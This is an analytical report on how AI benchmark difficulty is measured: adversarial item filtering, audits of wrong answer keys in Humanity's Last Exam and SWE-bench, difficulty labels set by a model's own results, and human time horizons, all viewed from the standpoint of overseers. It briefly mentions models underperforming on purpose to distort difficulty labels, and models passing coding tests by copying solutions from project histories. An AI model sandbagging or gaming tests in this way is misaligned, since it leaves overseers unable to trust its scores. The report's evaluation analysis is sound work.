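Fixed tests can have a similar gap if their developers select items that models fail. ARC-Challenge (2018), the harder part of the ARC school science test, contains only questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program relied on looking up text, and the other on which words tend to occur together. HellaSwag (2019) gives the start of an everyday scene and four possible continuations. Its developers used *adversarial filtering*, in which a model repeatedly tries to spot the false continuations and software replaces the ones that are too easy to spot. Humanity's Last Exam (2025) contains 2,500 expert-level questions. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models had failed it, with an allowance for one lucky guess on multiple-choice questions. Experts then reviewed the submissions.

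This kind of selection is useful because a test that every model passes can't measure progress, and expert time is too expensive to spend on questions that models already answer. It can also find failures that would surprise people. On HellaSwag, people chose the right continuation about 95% of the time, while the best models of 2019 were right less than half the time. Its developers had checked that people could still answer the items, so the test selected for items that were hard for models and easy for people.

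These tests leave out whatever the filtering models could already do. If a later model lacks one of those skills, the test has no items that would reveal the gap. The selection also goes out of date. ARC-Challenge was built from questions that two simple programs failed in 2018, and those failures are weak evidence of how hard the test is for a current language model.

Filtering items by one model's failures also puts that model at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 700 of 1,000 items and their errors are unrelated. If a developer keeps only the 300 items that A failed, B will solve about 210 of them and score 70%. A will score 0%, or a little more if it is retested and some of its failures were due to chance. Models that make similar errors to A, perhaps because they come from the same developer, will also look worse than they are.

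Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried 18 filtering models. Stronger filters produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models changed with the choice of filter. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately. The filtered tests also contained an unusually large share of items on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison of models depended heavily on disputed items.

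As with zero-success items in training, selecting failures concentrates wrong answer keys. Suppose that contributors write 10,000 questions, that 300 have wrong keys, and that the filtering models never happen to give the wrong answer in the key:

| Share of sound questions that the models solve | Sound questions left | Questions with wrong keys left | Share of the test with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
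| 50% | 4,850 | 300 | 6% |
| 80% | 1,940 | 300 | 13% |
| 95% | 485 | 300 | 38% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row. The share of wrong answer keys rises only because better models answer more of the sound questions correctly, and the filter removes those questions. Expert review after the filter can lower this share, but the questions are hard by design, and many need a specialist in exactly the right field to check them.

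### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The largest audit so far found problems in much of the test. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts and several models check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 (27%) unchanged, revised 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain because they couldn't settle whether the question and answer were valid. Many revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so more than 27% of the answer keys were right.

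Running the same models on the old and new versions gives a better estimate of the harm. Seven models gained 8 to 12 percentage points across all text-only questions, and 30 to 40 points on those with a revised question or answer. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that roughly a quarter of the questions had an error that could affect the score.

GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on the revised questions. Its overall score implies that it solved about 40% of the others. The revised questions therefore looked much harder than the rest before the revision but turned out to be somewhat easier. We would expect this if the original filter had let in many ordinary questions because their answer keys were wrong.

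However, the audit may exaggerate the gain. Models helped to check the answers and sometimes proposed corrections, so the revised keys could favour answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but they could see the models' answers when they did. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, and two of the models they chose to evaluate were Alibaba's own Qwen models.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a smaller review of the physics questions, in which 16 of 99 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. One about metal fatigue requires choosing a maximum number of load cycles. The official solution uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that picks it gets no credit, however good its reasoning.

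Failed questions can also help developers find such errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, manually checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys among 25 such questions in a high-school exam and none in two other exams. The remaining questions were genuinely difficult, depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the model couldn't see.

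### Audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and automatic tests decide whether a model has fixed each one. OpenAI chose the problems from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three software engineers, and didn't select for problems that models had failed. But as models improved, only the unsolved problems could still distinguish between the best models, and the benchmark's errors were concentrated in those problems.

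OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.
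- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full test. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. To keep improving, models would soon have had to pass the flawed problems' checks, which a good programmer might well fail.

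Some models could solve problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, because they had probably seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these problems. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model correctly recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

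The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited that test as well, an automated process flagged 200 tasks (27%) as broken, and human reviewers identified 249 (34%). OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

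A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but only 531 tasks in the benchmark were free of the faults that the automated process flagged. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that OpenAI now considers broken. An audit of only that model's failures would have missed these. The audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same limit, because it covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. The other 362 problems may also contain faults, such as tests that accept a wrong solution and so make a problem look easy.

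## What can overseers miss when difficulty is set by the model's own results?

A test can include every item an overseer needs and still mislead them if the developer sorts the items badly in the report. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 items, 500 that people find easy and 500 that they find hard. The model always fails 50 of the easy items and 150 of the hard ones, and always solves the other 800.

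If the developer sorts the items by the model's own results, the model scores 100% on 800 "easy" items and 0% on 200 "hard" ones, but only because the groups were defined that way. If the developer sorts the same results by human difficulty, the model scores 90% on the easy items and 70% on the hard ones. An overseer can then see that the model fails one easy task in ten. This matters because people tend to check difficult work closely and accept simple work with little checking.

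Now suppose the developer replaces this model with model A, which solves 100 more of the items that people find hard. The table also shows another possible successor, model B, which solves the 50 easy items that the original failed and 50 more of the hard ones.

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on its own "easy" items | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Score on its own "hard" items | 0% | 0% | 0% |
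| Number of its own "hard" items | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of those that people find easy | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Score on items that people find easy | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Score on items that people find hard | 70% | 90% | 80% |

Model A's "hard" group is half the size of the original model's, and people would find half of its items easy, compared with a quarter of the original's. Model A is no worse at easy items, since it fails the same 50 as the original, but they make up a larger share of its failures. A report that uses only the top three rows hides this and makes A and B look identical, although B is the better choice for simple work that nobody checks.

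### Groups that change with every model

The shrinking "hard" group is a sign of progress, but its size gives only the total number of failures, which an overseer already knows from overall accuracy. Real success rates also fall between 0% and 100%, so a developer might call an item hard if the model's rate is below 30%, but then every model must score below 30% on its hard items. Dividing the items into equal thirds removes that limit but doesn't help much. The original model would score 40% on its hardest third, and models A and B would both score 70%.

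Sorting items by the model's own results can hide a decline in the same way. Suppose an update makes the original model fail 40 more of the items that people find easy and solve 40 more of the items they find hard. Its score on the easy items falls from 90% to 82%, while its overall accuracy stays at 80%. If the developer re-sorts the items by the updated model's results, the report again shows 100% on 800 items and 0% on 200.

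The developer could instead keep the original model's groups and test later models on them. The updated model would score 95% on the old "easy" group and 20% on the old "hard" one, so an overseer could see that it had lost some skills and gained others. The overseer needs results from both groups. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims that models have improved themselves, points out that losses are visible only on problems a model already solves, and gains only on problems it doesn't.

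Even fixed difficulty groups describe only the model whose results defined them. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the steps in medical reasoning, has a "hard" subset of 700 samples. Each sample had to come from a question that GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly in all 8 attempts. Nine other models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on the subset than on the full test, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the same on both. The paper calls the subset model-dependent and not uniformly harder. This is fairly weak evidence about difficulty labels, because samples also had to meet three other conditions, and answering a question is a different task from finding an error in reasoning.

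### Change without learning

Fixed groups create a further problem when the labels come from only a few attempts. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% on each of 1,000 items and makes four attempts at each. It has a 1 in 16 chance of failing all four attempts at an item, so about 62 items look impossible. If the developer tests those items again, the model's score on its "hardest" items will rise from 0% to about 50%, although it has learned nothing. The 62 or so items it solved on all four attempts will show an equally false decline from 100% to about 50%.

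Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An extreme result usually owes something to luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. The effect is smaller when items really differ in difficulty. If the true success rates range evenly from 0% to 100%, an item with $c$ correct answers in $K$ attempts has an expected success rate on retest of

$$\frac{c+1}{K+2}$$

For items with no correct answers, this gives:

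| Attempts per item | Items out of 1,000 that fail them all | Expected success rate on retest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 17% |
| 8 | 111 | 10% |
| 16 | 59 | 6% |
| 64 | 15 | 1.5% |

With four attempts per item, a developer who trains the model between the two tests would wrongly credit the training with 17 points of improvement. This false gain almost disappears with 64 attempts per item, but labelling the items then takes 64,000 answers.

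A remedy that takes less work is to use the first four attempts at each item only to form the groups, then measure the starting score on fresh attempts. In the example where every item has a true success rate of 50%, the 62 "hard" items would score about 50% before training, and about 50% afterward if training taught the model nothing. This would remove the false gain, but the label would still be wrong because those items are no harder than the others.

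*Phantom Gains* follows this procedure, with 8 attempts per problem for selection and 128 new attempts for the starting score. The average success rate of the selected problems moved only from 52.2% to 55.2%. The shift was probably small because the researchers wanted problems of middling difficulty, where lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out in a group made up entirely of failures.

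Selecting the version with the best score causes the opposite error. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes repeated changes to a *harness*, the software that surrounds a model and supplies things like instructions and tools. In three rounds, the accepted versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. An inflated score can also set too high a standard for the next round, making a harmless change look like a decline. The researchers therefore remeasure each accepted version before they judge the next one.

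Rough difficulty labels can still be good enough for large groups of tasks. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses past runs to choose a small set of coding tasks, then evaluates the choice only on later runs. Difficulty levels estimated from a single run kept their order on all the remaining runs. Individual tasks were much less stable, and in a collection of runs by different models, two runs disagreed on 21% of the tasks on average. An overseer can put some trust in the order of the levels, but much less in the label on a particular task.

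### Looking for a safe range

Overseers want to know which tasks are so easy that the model never gets them wrong. Sorting tasks by the model's own results always produces a range of such tasks, even for a poor model. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a range using the tasks' difficulty for humans and rarely found one.

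The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models had to add numbers, unscramble words, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and rearrange information such as schedules and lists. The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to fail it. The rating depended on the number of carries for sums and the number of letters for scrambled words. They asked each question in 15 different wordings.

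Zhou and colleagues found that models generally did worse as human difficulty rose, and most of the correlations were high. This is compatible with the weak correlations in the exam studies because Zhou and colleagues sorted each kind of question into 30 groups and compared the groups' averages, which removes most of the differences between individual items. Their questions also covered a very wide range, such as sums with 1 to 100 digits.

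But the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest group in any of the five areas, after adjusting the science scores for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Newer models also avoided fewer questions than the earliest ones, and often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

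Errors on easy questions would be less worrying if people caught them. In a separate experiment, participants judged whether each of the models' answers was correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. They accepted few enough wrong answers to be considered safe in only two cases: easy sums, and scrambled words, which are simple to check, over a wider range of difficulty. On harder questions, people could recognise the difficulty but still often accepted wrong answers. Good human difficulty ratings would therefore help an overseer decide where to look, but wouldn't make the errors there easier to spot.

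Most of the participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more errors. The models are also old, and Zhou and colleagues left out those that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, both of which are now standard. Tests of current models are needed to show whether simple tasks still cause trouble.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including the flagship models of late 2026, on 544 tasks that most people can do. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill. More than half include an image. One prompt asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

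The researchers, who work at Google, made six attempts per prompt with each model. They report the ordinary success rate and a much stricter measure, the chance that four random attempts at each of the four prompts in a family are all correct. If $c_j$ of the six attempts at prompt $j$ are correct, that chance is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family gets 5/15, or 33%, for that family. Three mistakes on the same prompt bring it to zero. The table gives results for six of the models:

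| Model | Success rate | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematics and procedures | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
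| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude from the near-perfect third column that top models rarely lack the underlying ability and mostly fail to use it consistently. This overstates the models' ability, because a model gets full credit in that column even if it always fails one or more of a family's four prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts.

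GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. On average, it has a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four attempts at a prompt right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right. These figures are so close that nearly all its failures must come from about 11 prompts that it almost never solves. If the exam's prompts were sorted by the model's own results, more than 530 would be labeled easy and about 11 hard, but overseers couldn't see from the labels that people can solve those 11.

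Some of those 11 may have faulty answer keys. An audit by Claude Fable 5.2 found that only 3% of all answers marked wrong might be correct or defensible. But most of the answers marked wrong came from weaker models, so the share could be much higher on the few prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra fails.

#### How the exam's items were selected

The researchers kept only prompts that made models fail, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use. An original prompt qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 gave a wrong answer in four attempts. The variants had to pass a similar rule, with two more models. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd.

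The rule still lets in many items that models usually solve. If each of five models has a 95% chance of success on a prompt, there is a 64% chance that at least one of their 20 attempts will be wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison were released after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so their mistakes did not affect which prompts were selected. The researchers did use GPT-5.5 to select prompts, and it scored 84.5%, or 51.7% on the strict measure. Part of the large improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra may come from choosing prompts that GPT-5.5 or its contemporaries had failed.

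The human scores have a similar weakness. Four people tried each original prompt without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of them succeeded. They used the same answers to score the people, so no prompt they kept could have a human score below 75%. People were right 90.8% of the time on the kept prompts, compared with 80.3% before selection, when a reviewer attributed almost all the errors to the people rather than the prompts. A new group would probably score between the two figures.

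Either way, the best models make fewer mistakes per attempt than individual people did. The exam has no human result for the strict measure, which requires all 16 attempts to be right, but people might do badly on it. Someone with a 90.8% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. The case for a gap therefore depends on where the mistakes occur.

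#### Where people and models fail

People were least accurate on mathematics (76%) and reasoning (77%) and most accurate on vision (84%). Model accuracy showed the opposite pattern, falling from 98% on mathematics to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower kinds of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always solved, but found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, where models did poorly.

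How the researchers chose prompts may explain part of this reversal. Every candidate prompt had to make at least one model fail, so writers may have needed long or fiddly mathematical prompts, which would also be hard for people. For counting, though, a simple picture may have been enough to make a model fail. The human figures also cover all 315 candidate prompts, while the model figures cover only the 136 that remained.

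Models from different companies often failed the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts in the family had only 11 failures in total. If difficulty were measured by the models' pooled results, that variant would count as very hard. It passed a manual check for consistency and clarity and may be easy for people, but the human testers saw only the original prompts.

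Which categories were harder for a model also depended on how long it reasoned. At its low reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on the strict measure for mathematics and 66.8% for vision. At its high setting, it scored 97.5% for mathematics but only 69.9% for vision, so mathematics went from the harder category to the easier one. An overseer who sees only the labels "easy" and "hard" would need to know which setting produced them.

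Results from models even affect which prompts the public can read. Google has released 28 of the 136 families and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them. To choose the public families, the researchers used item response theory to estimate difficulty from model results. They then took the original prompts that best separated strong models from weak ones at each level. The released families rank the models almost exactly as the full exam does. But, as in adaptive tests, this method is less likely to select prompts that strong and weak models fail about equally often, which might be the ones an overseer would learn most from seeing.

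### Counting, tracing and comparing

Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that models had failed. Zhang and colleagues used software to generate the images for ActiveVision, their 85-item picture test, and didn't keep only the ones that a model got wrong. They did design the tasks to require repeated looking, which they expected models to do badly. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models without tools, solved no items in 11 of the 17 kinds of task.

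Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest multiplied the cost per item by almost a hundred, but its score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. When models counted objects, they missed a larger share as the number of objects grew. When they followed a path through a picture and listed what it passed, they usually went wrong within the first step or two.

The models' mistakes in comparing pictures would be especially hard for an overseer to catch. Some items asked which parts of two panels differed. At medium effort and above, GPT-5.5 nearly always reported no differences, so it missed every real one and raised no false alarms. That answer looks ordinary, so someone would have to inspect the panels to find out that it was wrong. Even the agents that wrote image-analysis code sometimes accepted results that they could have disproved by glancing at their own annotated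 picture.

ActiveVision dates from July 2026, and a search in early December found no scores for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do much better. GPT-5.5's results are still useful for comparing the two tests, because it scored 84.5% on Humanity's First Exam and 10.6% on ActiveVision. People find both tests fairly easy, so a human rating of "easy" is also a poor guide to how well a particular model will do.

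Newer models have similar trouble with some everyday scenes, according to *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a test that Elorian built with Scale AI. One question shows a photograph of a long shelf of law books with gaps and asks whether two more white books would fit. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each incorrectly answered no on all three attempts. They also gave the same wrong answer when asked whether the chains on a horse-drawn plough were under load. Elorian chose these examples to show failures, so they don't indicate how common such errors are. But an overseer who used one of these models to check another's answer would have found complete agreement.

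### From a gap to a mistake

These studies show that models fail at some tasks people find easy, but not that labels based on a model's own results have ever caused an overseer to make a mistake. A non-exhaustive search found no documented case. Documenting one would require a record of the decision, the labels behind it, and some reason to think that human ratings would have changed the decision. Developers and overseers seldom publish all of that, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. A model able to underperform on purpose could also distort labels based on its own results.

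Difficulty labels based on model results already affect published scores. Google DeepMind's *MKA* (2026) tests professional work with complicated visual files, such as engineering drawings and clinical scans. Experts wrote about 70 marking criteria per task. The results of a panel of models then determined which criteria count as "regression", the basic checks that models should pass, and which count as "climb", the harder ones meant to separate strong models. The headline score counts only the climb criteria, according to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026).

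The benchmark's developers sensibly kept the four models they tested out of the labelling panel and reported the regression scores as well. All four models scored between 95% and 97% on the regression criteria and between 50% and 57% on the climb criteria. The developers take this as confirmation that the differences between leading models lie in the climb criteria. But this pattern was likely from the start, because when one group of models passes a criterion, other strong models usually pass it too.

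A model can score above 95% on the regression criteria and still fail some basic requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.8% on the regression criteria, 53.0% on the climb criteria and 71.0% overall, which implies that the regression criteria carry about 42% of the weight. If all criteria counted equally, there would be about 29 regression criteria per task, and the model would fail slightly more than one of them per task on average. A client might care more about one missed basic requirement than about several missed refinements, but the headline score wouldn't reflect that.

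## What other measures of difficulty are there, and what are their faults?

Sorting results by how hard tasks are for people can expose failures that a model's own success rate hides. But human difficulty labels have serious faults, and some researchers think they are unsuitable for studying models. Developers can instead time people on a task, rate the skills it requires, keep a set of items unchanged for years, or ask a model to predict what people will find hard.

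### The case against human difficulty

Expert ratings are quick to collect, but they agree only moderately with students' actual results, according to research reviewed in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. Kordi and colleagues found that common substitutes, such as question length and the number of solution steps, don't agree consistently with one another.

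Success rates from large groups are much better, but they require many answers per item. The difficulty values in *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) are based on a median of 2,155 student answers per item. Labeling a new 1,000-item test to that standard would take over two million answers. Exam boards collect such data anyway, but nobody does so for a developer's private coding tasks.

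Even a precise success rate reflects the testing conditions as well as the difficulty of the task. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about pictures, found that people's accuracy rose by an average of 14 percentage points when they knew the question while looking at the picture. Whether a task is labeled "easy for people" may therefore depend on how long they looked and what they were looking for.

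Human measures also fail to distinguish between the hardest tasks. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports three human judgments on each of 200 Dutch word puzzles. All three were wrong on 43 puzzles, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those. Human results give all 43 the same difficulty, and they would give no information about the difficulty of a research problem that nobody has solved.

Finally, how hard people find a task can be a poor guide to where a model will fail. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a human baseline and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 82% on 500 questions about document collections. On 107 of the questions, one was right and the other wrong, compared with about 148 if their errors were unrelated. People mostly failed because they misunderstood what they had read. The model failed for that reason too, but just as often because it hadn't found the right material.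 This is a reason to prefer a measure based on models, as Kordi and colleagues do, if the aim is to explain or predict a model's results.

### Why overseers still need a human scale

An overseer instead wants to find where a model fails at tasks people would trust it to do, which requires some measure of what people expect. A difficulty scale that matched the model's results perfectly would be useless for this, because the model would never fail a task that the scale rated easy.

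In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) make a similar argument using 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. Students' error rates explained 18% of the variation in the models' average accuracy when the models reasoned at length. In a related analysis, disagreement among the models explained 77%. But that measure is partly circular. If a share $p$ of models solve a problem, their disagreement is $p(1-p)$, so it is calculated from the same results it is supposed to predict. Park and colleagues keep students' error rates as their measure of difficulty because no model influenced them.

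Results from other models can't replace the human scale either. In *HumanVQA*, at least 85% of participants answered each of 518 items correctly. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of these items. At least one model failed on each of the other 257, but nine or more models failed on only two. Different models failed on different easy items, so an overseer who wants to know about a particular model has to test that model.

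The cost of precise labels also matters less here, because an overseer usually needs to know only that most people can do a task, and testing a handful of people can show that. The lack of human results for tasks beyond human ability is a harder problem. People may expect such tasks to be difficult, but that doesn't help rank them by difficulty.

### How long a person needs

The best-known use of human completion time is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR is a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When it has no reliable times, it uses estimates from experts or times from quality checks. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits

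$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This closely resembles Rasch's formula, with $\ln h$ as the model's ability and $\ln t$ as the task's difficulty. People's times fix the difficulties in advance, so a model's failures can't change them.

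For a hypothetical model with a 12-hour horizon and $\beta = 0.6$, the formula gives a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task, 82% on a one-hour task and 91% on a 15-minute task. The model's 80% time horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, or about 71 minutes.

The average curve hides how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore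 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human times are also rough. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. It relies most on estimates for long tasks, which matter most for strong models. In January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Using only successful attempts introduces another error, because people who would have needed much longer may have given up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis with failed human attempts included.

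The table shows how much such choices change the 50% horizon. The starting estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on this measure in March 2026, was about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task under 15 minutes | Falls to 9 hours |
| Use only private tasks | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 |
| Fit other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% for recent models |
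| Correct for noise in human times | Falls by perhaps 30% for the strongest models, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Include failed human attempts | Rises by 28% to 47% |

The first row is a particular problem for an overseer. A model that stops failing very short tasks has plainly improved, yet its headline score drops by a quarter. This happens because a few failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. The 80% horizon does improve, almost doubling to over two hours. Anyone who cares about mistakes on simple work therefore shouldn't rely on the 50% figure.

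A 99% horizon would be closer to what an overseer wants. METR (2026) says measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

The trend is much more robust than the individual horizons. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. But that analysis couldn't test whether more skilled professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which might also affect the trend.

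METR warned that its older task suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and in November 2026 it published an expanded set of measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One open-ended task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the range that can be measured, but timing people on them is expensive. Five attempts at a 40-hour task take 200 hours of professional work, even if everyone succeeds.

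### What a task demands

A rater can also judge a task's difficulty by what it requires, without considering who succeeds at it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines 18 scales for doing this. They cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual a task is. A language model rates each task on these scales, using written rubrics that describe each level from 0 to 5 and above.

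The result is a profile instead of a single number. A photograph of nine apples might need careful visual attention but very little knowledge, while a number theory problem might need a lot of knowledge but little visual attention. For each scale, the researchers look for the level at which a model's success rate falls to one half. They also use an item's profile to predict whether a model will solve it. Across 15 models and 63 kinds of task, these predictions were better than ones based on the item's text alone, especially for kinds of task the predictor hadn't seen.

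Educational testing has a related method, the *linear logistic test model*, which adds up the difficulty contributed by each mental operation:

$$b_i = \sum_k q_{ik}\,\eta_k$$

Here $q_{ik}$ is the number of times item $i$ requires operation $k$, and $\eta_k$ is how many logits that operation adds. If borrowing from a whole number adds 1.2 logits and simplifying a fraction adds 0.8, an item that requires both is 2 logits harder than one that requires neither. Researchers estimate these contributions from people's answers to existing items and can then predict the difficulty of a new one before anyone tries it.

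The value of demand ratings depends on whether the rubric covers whatever makes a task hard. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, has designers' ratings on seven kinds of demand. The need for precision had a correlation of 0.44 with the agents' failure rate, but the need to tell similar targets apart had a correlation of only 0.09. Overall difficulty levels did better at predicting averages. These are the pass rates for two ways of showing the agent a page:

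| Intended level | Text list of the page's elements | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Medium | 82.0% | 69.8% |
| Hard | 77.4% | 57.6% |
| Very hard | 71.4% | 49.5% |

In both columns, success falls as intended difficulty rises. Agents using screenshots fail 17% of the tasks meant to be easy, which the designers could discover without thousands of test-takers. But the same rise in intended difficulty lowered the agents' success rate by 16 points with text and 34 with screenshots, so an overseer can't tell from a demand rating how much trouble a particular system will have.

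Demand ratings can also cover tasks beyond human ability, because a rater can describe what a task requires without having solved it. This is their main advantage over human success rates, but the ratings of these tasks are also the hardest to check. A rater may overlook the step that makes an unsolved problem hard, and a model that applies the rubric may overlook the same things as the model being tested.

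### Items that never change

Developers can link new difficulty ratings to old ones by keeping some items, called *anchor items*, unchanged from one generation of models to the next. Suppose that every anchor has a difficulty of 0 on the old scale and a new model solves 80% of them. Under Rasch's formula, the model's ability is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If it solves half of a new batch of items that are all equally difficult, those items also have a difficulty of 1.39. If developers instead reset the scale so that the new model's ability was 0, the new items would have a difficulty of 0.

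The link holds only if models have improved evenly, but an overseer can avoid that assumption by choosing anchors based on people's results and comparing models' scores on them. Suppose 500 anchors are easy for people, and an updated model fails 15 that its predecessor solved but solves 5 that its predecessor failed. Its score drops by only two percentage points, but if each of those 20 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. An overseer who tested each model on a different random sample of items could easily miss such a decline.

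Human labels are more affordable for a fixed set of anchor items than for a test that changes every few months, because the developer pays for them only once. But models may eventually solve nearly all of the fixed set, and its items may leak into training data, after which a high score shows very little.

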